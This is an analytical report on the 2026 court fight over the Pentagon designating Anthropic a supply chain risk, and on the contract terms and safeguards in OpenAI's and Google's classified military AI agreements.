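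Testing a model before installation weakens the majority's worry, though tests could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual combat conditions. A stronger objection is that signing the Pentagon's terms would not have changed the model's weights. Government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared hidden changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she therefore concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the terms. The majority's reasoning still holds in a weaker form, because a company that has promised to allow every lawful use has less reason to train refusals into its models, and the Pentagon can hold it to the promise.

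Much of the difference between the courts comes from how closely each examined the Pentagon's reasons. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

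### The refusals and the raid

The refusals that the majority relied on look less alarming in detail. The best documented case was in 2025, when Claude declined to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin found that the agency was using the commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem after learning of it. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists other refused requests from the appeal record, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but the examples fit the commercial model's known reluctance to handle classified material. It is not clear that any of them involved Claude Gov.

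Katsas also cited the quarrel over the raid on Venezuela, which he said was about whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an ongoing operation. He wrote that it left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. But according to the record in California, Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. In his own memo, Michael called the use "clearly permitted" by the contract. An official might still have taken the executive's question to Palantir as a warning about how Anthropic would behave in a less clear case, and that may be enough under a reasonableness test.

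### Punishment for speech, or for refusing a term

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says on public issues, and the two courts disagreed on whether the Pentagon had done so.

Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without those statements, and it could not. The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits on Claude for two years and negotiated politely in private. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

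According to the D.C. Circuit majority, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Steptoe reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no link between the speech and the harm.

The rulings conflict partly because the courts were judging somewhat different acts. A ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor are hard to explain as a response to a disputed clause, while an exclusion from Pentagon work is easier to explain that way. Still, the timing and Michael's language seem to count against the Pentagon in both cases, and Lin's account of the evidence is more convincing on this point. The majority's best argument is that Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years without any trouble until it refused the clause.

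The rulings also differed on procedure. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a fair chance to contest them. It treated the steps Hegseth had skipped as harmless, because hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" his decision. Lin refused to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference under the statute in her case. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from 18 August, which found that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before finalising its listing as a Chinese military company.

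Michael abandoned his most serious technical claim within about three weeks of making it, which suggests that an earlier exchange with Anthropic would have been useful. But Anthropic would still have refused the clause, and Hegseth had publicly called his decision final. An official who has made up his mind can always argue that a hearing would have changed nothing, so a rule that accepts this excuse gives suppliers the least protection in the cases where they most need a hearing.

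### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had expressed doubts at the hearing on 19 May, telling Anthropic's lawyer, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she read section 4713 as requiring the same kind of hostile intent as the older law. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

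She also described what the ruling would mean for a contractor in Anthropic's position: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This fairly describes the result of the majority's reading, but it doesn't by itself show that the reading is wrong, because Congress sometimes writes a law more broadly than the problem that prompted it, and judges usually apply the law as written.

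In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the lawyer Kevin Frazier criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law describe different threats. He accepts that such statements don't settle a statute's meaning, and judges vary in how much weight they give them.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. Its main complaint is that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice the statute requires, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored plain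 evidence of retaliation. Those earlier decisions probably include the one on Hesai.

The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That is hard to accept, because law firms have been warning contractors about the ruling's reach and many outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic, including former military leaders, civil liberties organisations, trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. The opinion lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

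As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. That day the legal site Lawfare published Samuel Morse's article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the court to take it because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. No report of a decision had appeared by early December. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold since spring because both sides had asked to wait for the ruling in Washington.

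### What a supplier with use restrictions now risks

Appeals under section 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can adopt a narrower reading. Unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress intervenes, the majority's view applies to every supplier of information technology to the US government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government sees as its operational needs.

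Giving the customer a copy of the model does not protect a supplier. Anthropic lost even though it had less control over Claude on classified networks than almost any company that sells AI as a service. The majority's reasoning would apply more easily to a provider that runs the model on its own servers, behind its own filters, because that provider really can interrupt the customer's use. Lin thought that Anthropic's public insistence on its terms was the opposite of sabotage, but under section 4713 a limit can be a risk whether it is public or hidden.

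A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause could still be designated a security risk, because its model may refuse a lawful request. In practice, the Pentagon is unlikely to use this power against a supplier it is happy with, and more likely to use it against one that officials have quarrelled with. A company whose restrictions officials tolerate today has little legal protection if they change their minds.

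The statute still requires the agency head to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. A supplier could make that finding harder to justify by offering milder measures itself. It could list the model's known refusals, let the Pentagon keep a version it has tested, and promise in the contract not to train use restrictions into later versions without telling the customer. It could also grant the right to retrain the model, which would remove most of the Pentagon's worry but also most of the developer's safeguards. None of this is certain to work, since the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing short of immediate exclusion would be enough.

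Being designated a security risk costs a supplier far more than losing a contract, because it stops other contractors from using the supplier's product in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the measures in the California case would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Yet Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* also describes a surge in public use of Claude. A small firm that sells mainly to the armed forces could not expect such support from the public, and would probably give in much sooner.

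The exclusion does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. The firm also thought the Pentagon might be exceeding its powers by suggesting that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to government contracts. Other lawyers advise contractors to treat the ban as fully in force.

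### The freedom to stop buying

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, so neither court had to decide that question. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her injunctions never required it to use Claude.

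The Pentagon argued that refusing to buy from Anthropic would not address its role as a subcontractor to Palantir. Lin replied that Michael never gave this reason in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors. The rule she cited as an example exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard AI model, so the Pentagon's argument has some merit. But the Pentagon could also have required Palantir, in its contract with the company, to use a different model.

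Lin identified one limit on the government's freedom to stop buying. She asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not give a yes or no. Lin considered it already settled that it would. The D.C. Circuit did not hold otherwise, since it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract. When a supplier argues for its terms in public, as Anthropic did, it is harder for any court to tell whether officials acted because of the contract or to stop the criticism.

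## OpenAI's agreement, a cloud service with the developer's safeguards

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it had almost the same limits as Anthropic but planned to enforce them differently. Anthropic had delivered copies of Claude and relied on terms without being able to monitor compliance, whereas OpenAI would run its models as a service with its own safeguards. This is the fullest published example of a military AI service agreement, although OpenAI has released only a few paragraphs of the contract, along with its own explanations.

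At first it was unclear what kind of contract OpenAI's agreement was. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a critique by a procurement-law scholar, pointed out that without knowing this, nobody could judge whether the limits were enforceable. A lawsuit has since forced the Pentagon to release more than 400 pages of contract papers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), they include a 27 February amendment to the prototype deal OpenAI signed in 2025. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* describes that deal as an other transaction agreement, so its rules on disputes and termination are those the two sides negotiated.

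### Three limits and four layers

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI claims that four layers of protection enforce these limits better than any earlier classified agreement did, including Anthropic's.

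The first layer is cloud deployment, which means the models run in data centres and never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. The Pentagon therefore has no copy that it could retrain or strip of its refusals, and every request must pass through a system that OpenAI helps to run.

That system includes the second layer, which OpenAI calls its safety stack. It combines the refusals trained into the model with classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over this layer and can update it. This is the only layer that can stop a request before the model answers, but it works only when the purpose is clear from the request. It should catch an order to score citizens by loyalty, but it might well miss a request to summarise the movements of 4,000 phones, because the list may not show whether the owners live in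 Ohio or Yemen.

OpenAI staff with security clearance, the third layer, could supply some of that missing context, since an engineer sitting with analysts may know which office wants the list and why. The February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands and in theatres of war. According to The Intercept, the amendment describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system. In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that embedded staff "will provide oversight". The same people may therefore have to help a commander use the product and also watch him for misuse. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that such close cooperation "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". The cooperation could also be OpenAI's best source of information. But a few engineers cannot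 follow every query, and secrecy rules might stop one who noticed a breach from describing it to colleagues without clearance.

The contract terms, the fourth layer, give OpenAI grounds to object. They prevent a use only if officials comply.

### What OpenAI can see

In February OpenAI wrote that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. To do that, someone at the company has to read classified requests, or at least the alerts the classifiers raise. OpenAI has not explained who receives the alerts or whether anyone may discuss them outside the secure network. The February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might answer these questions, but the government blacked out all of it.

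OpenAI's later statements are more modest. In its May letter, ten weeks after the agreement, OpenAI described the technical guardrails as something it "will incorporate". In its July national security principles, it accepted that in very sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited". The principles make government officials mainly responsible for oversight, and add audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), from August, states that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it".

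These statements do not flatly contradict OpenAI's February promise, because a company can check its own contract terms without supervising a government. But they suggest that OpenAI expects to see less than "independently verify" implied. Anthropic could not see the risk scores that its own monitoring tool produced. OpenAI's position is better only if someone at the company gets its monitoring results and can act on them.

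### "All lawful purposes"

The published text opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the clause Hegseth had demanded of every supplier in January. It also requires use to be consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

OpenAI's public red line on weapons is simple, but the contract adds two qualifications. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons "independently", and only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" calls for "human control". The same sentence restricts other high-stakes decisions only where those rules already require human approval. An official could therefore stay within the contract while crossing OpenAI's public red line.

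### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The ban therefore depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon policy on such weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

The directive permits these weapons under conditions that the Department of Defense has summarised. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Senior officials must also review some autonomous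 weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the 2023 text "a clarification, not a major change".

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgement as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. A commander might exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by choosing an area and a two-hour period and letting a drone attack any tank it finds there.

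This matters for OpenAI because its clause applies where policy requires "human control", a phrase that is missing from the directive's central standard. The Pentagon could argue that no policy requires human control, in which case the ban would forbid nothing. A court might treat "human control" as equivalent to the directive's standard, but the test would then be whether human judgement was "appropriate", and the Pentagon decides that first. Even the term "autonomous weapons" is disputed, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means.

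The contract also cites the directive by its date and notes that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. This suggests that the contract does not exclude such weapons altogether.

### Whether the cloud keeps a model out of weapons

OpenAI also argues on technical grounds that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which its agreement forbids.

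For some weapons this is a good argument. A drone that sent each camera image to a distant data centre would have to wait for every answer, and would lose its guidance when the enemy jammed its radio. In the last seconds of an attack, a small program on the drone is therefore more useful than a large remote model. OpenAI told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and computing power. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on their own chips.

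But a model in a data centre can also control a weapon. A missile battery at a fixed site may have a cable connection that nobody can jam. Strike planning takes place before launch, when there is time for thousands of queries. A cloud model could choose targets from satellite images and pass the coordinates to other software, which would launch drones that fly themselves. Keeping the weights in the data centre would not prevent the model from selecting targets.

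Keeping a model in the cloud gives OpenAI a chance to notice when a weapon is using it. The weapon would send a steady stream of similar requests, which a classifier could detect and block. This argument is stronger than the one about edge devices, but it holds only if OpenAI can see the traffic and considers the use forbidden.

OpenAI may not always forbid weapons that pick their own targets. Under its July principles, targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, for how long and over what area. OpenAI promises extra scrutiny of tools that automate much of the targeting process. A weapon that picked its own targets within those bounds could satisfy the principles and still count as autonomous under the directive. *Our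 approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the principles consistent with OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons, but OpenAI has not explained how it would treat such a weapon.

### Surveillance and the word "intentionally"

The original surveillance clause required the Pentagon to handle "private information" in line with the Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other existing rules, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It also banned domestic police work except where the law allows it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the clause would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers, which is the gap that worried Amodei.

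Users and OpenAI staff protested, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. Altman admitted that announcing the deal in a rush "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, OpenAI published two further sentences. The first states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon states its understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data. Axios reported at the time that nobody had formally signed the change, though OpenAI presents it as part of the agreement.

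The sentence on purchased data is probably OpenAI's most valuable gain. Tillipman warns that the addition's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", may reduce it to a restatement of rules that the Pentagon interprets for itself. That reading fits the addition's first sentence better than its second, the one on purchased data. Agencies can generally buy these records lawfully, so mentioning them would be pointless unless it restricted the agencies.

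Tillipman is more persuasive on "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a suspected foreign agent, using purchased phone records. The map will include Americans, perhaps with their home addresses and daily routines. The analyst could say that he complied because he did not set out to monitor Americans. Tillipman suggests that the parties should either define domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or have each one trigger controls. The published text does neither. The term "U.S. persons" in surveillance law also usually means only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a temporary visa would probably have no protection.

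OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the published clauses, and it may not cover intelligence staff at ordinary military commands. In March, when The Intercept (2026) asked about the contract's specific language, OpenAI sent only links to Altman's earlier statements.

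### Whether the contract freezes the law

Much of the contract refers to existing rules, which the government could change. OpenAI says the contract cites the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that use must stay within those standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote on X that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

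In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that the published words of OpenAI's agreement do not fix the law at a certain date. "Lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey later laws as well. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date can write a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. The published text has no such clause, and it would be strange for OpenAI to have one and not publish it.

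They also cite cases in which courts held that governments cannot bargain away their power to legislate. In one, from 1911, a railway had given an injured couple free travel for life, and the Supreme Court let the railway stop honouring the promise after Congress banned free passes. These cases are weaker support because they show that a contract cannot prevent Congress from forbidding something, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that the Pentagon will start to allow something it now restricts. An agency may promise not to do something the law permits, as it does whenever it accepts a restrictive software licence, so the Pentagon could have agreed to follow its 2023 policy for the length of the contract.

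But the Pentagon does not seem to have agreed to freeze the policy. The directive's date appears only in the sentence about testing, while the ban refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. Mulligan's explanation would help if the Pentagon had shared her understanding at the time, but courts give little weight to one side's unspoken intention. Even if the agreement did freeze the policy, OpenAI might recover only money if the Pentagon broke it. In *Winstar* the government was free to change the law, though it was liable for breaking its promise.

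Pentagon policy is already changing. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that future war may require completely autonomous systems. It does not authorise such weapons now, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Trump's June memorandum also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, to reflect what AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". If the new version is looser, the Pentagon and OpenAI may have to decide which version their contract refers to.

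### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

Tillipman asks which term prevails if OpenAI's safety stack refuses something that "all lawful purposes" would permit. The published clauses do not give either priority. OpenAI could argue that its filters are among the "safety and oversight protocols" that the military's use must be consistent with. But Howard and Versweyveld argue that no such protocols were well established when the parties signed, and that the military could probably set its own.

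Many refusals would be mistakes, such as a filter for violent content blocking a report on bomb damage, and both sides would want to fix those. Refusals that OpenAI intends would be harder to resolve. OpenAI would have the advantage at first, because the request stays blocked until someone changes the filter, but the Pentagon has ways to push back. Tillipman thinks one can reasonably read Hegseth's January memorandum as directed against technical guardrails as well as contract terms. A stricter classifier might also count as the kind of unapproved change that Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent. Since September, the D.C. Circuit's ruling has also allowed the Pentagon to treat a limit built into a model as a supply chain risk.

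Altman seemed to know that he had little leverage. He told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract version released by the Pentagon, numbered P00003, asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This suggests that the Pentagon wanted few refusals before the February deal. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says that the Pentagon released an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final version does not include it. Biddle's request had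 excluded drafts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI's account may well be true, because an agency can easily release the wrong file and a signature on P00003 does not show which wording the parties signed. But the Pentagon did make the request, three weeks before OpenAI announced that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off".

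### Ending the contract

If the government broke the terms, OpenAI says, "we could terminate it". Tillipman sees two problems with this remedy.

The contractor can terminate the agreement only after it learns of a forbidden use and establishes that it was a breach, and by then the surveillance or strike has already happened. In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI said it would first "work with the Department to remediate" any breach it found. That may be sensible, since cancelling a wartime service over one analyst's query would do a lot of harm for little benefit. But a single breach would then probably bring no penalty visible to outsiders.

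The government may also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement, had Anthropic told them to stop using it. When the Pentagon later chose to remove Claude, it needed seven months. OpenAI has more technical leverage than Anthropic did because it can, in principle, stop answering requests. To prevent that, an official would have to force the company to keep the service running, or perhaps order the data centre's operator to do so.

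The standard duty to keep working during a dispute applies to an "other transaction" agreement only if the parties wrote it in, and the public does not know whether they did.

OpenAI's threat to leave still has some value before a breach, because officials who rely on its model have a reason to avoid quarrels with the company. But the threat is strongest when the Pentagon has no substitute, which is also when the government would be most willing to use its emergency powers. As the Pentagon adds suppliers, it needs those powers less, but OpenAI's departure also matters less.

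### ChatGPT Mil and the first months of use

In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil. Work on it had begun in February, and OpenAI had expected to launch it in early July. It handles unclassified work, including sensitive non-public documents, and is open to more than three million people for tasks such as logistics and drafting. Nextgov describes a long preparation in which one Pentagon agency builds a separate environment while the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Fortune (2026) reports that the data stays within that environment and that OpenAI does not train on it. The Pentagon's news service announced a version of xAI's Grok at the same time, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, so the competitor Altman had in mind is now available on the same site.

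ChatGPT Mil is a weak test of the red lines. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, and an employee reconciling supply records is unlikely to come near a forbidden use.

The classified service is the main test of OpenAI's safeguards, but almost no evidence about it is public. OpenAI has not published how many requests its classifiers blocked, whether its staff ever objected to a use, or what happened if they did. The little indirect evidence comes from Emil Michael, who said in September that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude. They probably would not have preferred them if the filters had often stopped their work. If the filters rarely did, it may be because nobody asked for anything forbidden, or because the filters permit most of what a targeting staff needs.

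Maven belongs to Palantir, so a layered contract like the one for Claude may govern OpenAI's models there. Nobody has published the terms, so it is unclear whether the safeguards OpenAI described in February apply in full.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman's broader complaint is that the United States now regulates military AI through individual deals. Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which binds everyone, a contract binds only those who sign it, and the next deal may drop its terms. She wants Congress and the courts to settle the rules on domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight. Civilian agencies may be following the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse requests because of a supplier's policies.

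The March amendment partly supports her complaint. Two executives rewrote a rule on the surveillance of Americans within days, and the public learned of it from a post on X. But the new wording covered purchased data, a gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. The parties to a contract can amend it faster than Congress can change the law, at least when the supplier needs to calm its customers and the buyer has just lost another supplier.

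OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it backs legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. Such legislation would also protect OpenAI commercially, because it would bind competitors willing to offer the Pentagon fewer limits. In August, OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for the public bodies that oversee government use of AI.

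## Google's classified agreement, a service without a supplier veto

In April 2026, two months after OpenAI announced its agreement, Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. OpenAI had kept "full discretion" over the safeguards on its service, whereas Google promised to help change its safeguards whenever the government asked. Google still owns Gemini but gave up most of its say over how the Pentagon uses the model.

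The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, citing one anonymous source. Google's public sector unit told the site that the agreement amended an existing contract, according to The Jerusalem Post. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified, and Reuters could not verify the report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through a source familiar with the deal that the agreement permits "all lawful use", but the other terms are less certain.

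According to this account, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

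### Why the limits may not bind

The sentence on surveillance and weapons uses "should not", which in a contract usually expresses a recommendation, whereas OpenAI's March amendment uses "shall not", the normal wording for a duty. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That may be slightly too harsh, because judges prefer to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and the parties did "agree" to this one. But the same contract allows every lawful purpose and denies Google a veto, so a court would have good reason to treat the sentence as a statement of intent.

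It is also unclear whether the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" apply only to weapons or also to surveillance. If they apply to both, the Pentagon could monitor Americans on a large scale as long as an official supervised the work. A Google spokesperson's public statement does not settle the question because it used much the same word order.

The sentence on weapons in Google's contract is not a ban, though its wording would make a better one than OpenAI's. OpenAI's ban applies only where existing rules require human control. Google's wording is wider because it has no such condition, and it also names target selection, the task a model in a data centre is most likely to perform.

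A weak contract term would matter less if the service itself refused forbidden requests, a safeguard OpenAI relies on. Google's duty to adjust its filters undermines that protection. Google already lets ordinary developers loosen several of Gemini's content filters, and an army has good reason to want fewer mistaken refusals. But the Pentagon, unlike those developers, can apparently oblige Google to go further than it wants to.

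The reported duty covers settings and filters and does not mention retraining, so Gemini may still refuse requests that Google trained it to refuse. Since the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, Google has had a reason to remove those refusals too.

Google might still object to an unlawful use, since it gave up its veto only over lawful decisions. But it would first have to learn of the use, which would take place on a classified network, and then disagree with the government's lawyers about what the law allows.

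### Google's defence and the staff letter

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. The spokesperson listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as areas of work, and defended providing API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google also said it remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

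Few people would object to the uses on that list, but the contract allows many others. The point about a consortium is more serious. If several companies already supply models on similar terms, Google's refusal would probably not stop the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do.

More than 600 employees objected in a letter delivered to Sundar Pichai on the day Google signed the amendment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. They argued that rejecting classified work was the only way to prevent misuse of Google's AI. In 2018 a staff protest had led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse, but this time the company signed before the letter could have any effect.

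The signers' reasoning is sound but limited. Google's staff cannot check what happens on a classified network, and its managers probably cannot either, so the company has full control only until it signs the agreement. Refusing would have protected only against the misuse of Google's models, which is all the signers claimed.

Google still turns down some military work. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million prize contest to build technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. General-purpose models are good at turning speech into instructions, so the April agreement might let the Pentagon use Gemini for part of the task that Google had declined. Google's only basis for objecting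 would be the "should not" sentence.

### How competition loosens the terms

Google had removed its own main obstacle a year earlier, in February 2025, when it deleted from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had included weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

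Competition between American suppliers intensified in 2026. Anthropic lost its contract over two restrictions, and OpenAI kept its filters although Sam Altman expected a rival, probably xAI, to do whatever the government wanted. xAI signed "without apparent restrictions", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), though nobody has published its contract. The Next Web thought the language of Google's agreement appeared to give the Pentagon the broadest discretion of all.

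Altman's prediction describes a conflict between revenue and public safety. The people a safeguard protects, such as Americans whose location records an agency buys or families living near a target, are not parties to the contract and pay nothing for it. The customer prefers fewer refusals, so if a rival offers a similar model with fewer safeguards, each safeguard a developer keeps puts sales at risk.

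Four deals with mostly secret terms are weak evidence for a general race to the bottom. Rivalry was also not the only pressure, since Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was a warning to every other supplier. Public opinion pushed toward stronger limits at least once, before OpenAI's March amendment. Still, Google signed weaker limits than OpenAI had two months earlier, which is hard to explain unless both sides knew that other suppliers were available.

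The main reply is that having several suppliers reduces the power of any one of them. The Pentagon learned this from its dependence on Claude. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said of the Google deal that avoiding reliance on a single vendor was a priority. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump's June memorandum made this policy for all national security agencies, directing them to bring in leading models quickly "from multiple vendors".

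The policy is easiest to see on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. When it launched in December 2025, Gemini was the only model available, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, quotes an official who said the Pentagon was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", but Google had the portal to itself for almost nine months.

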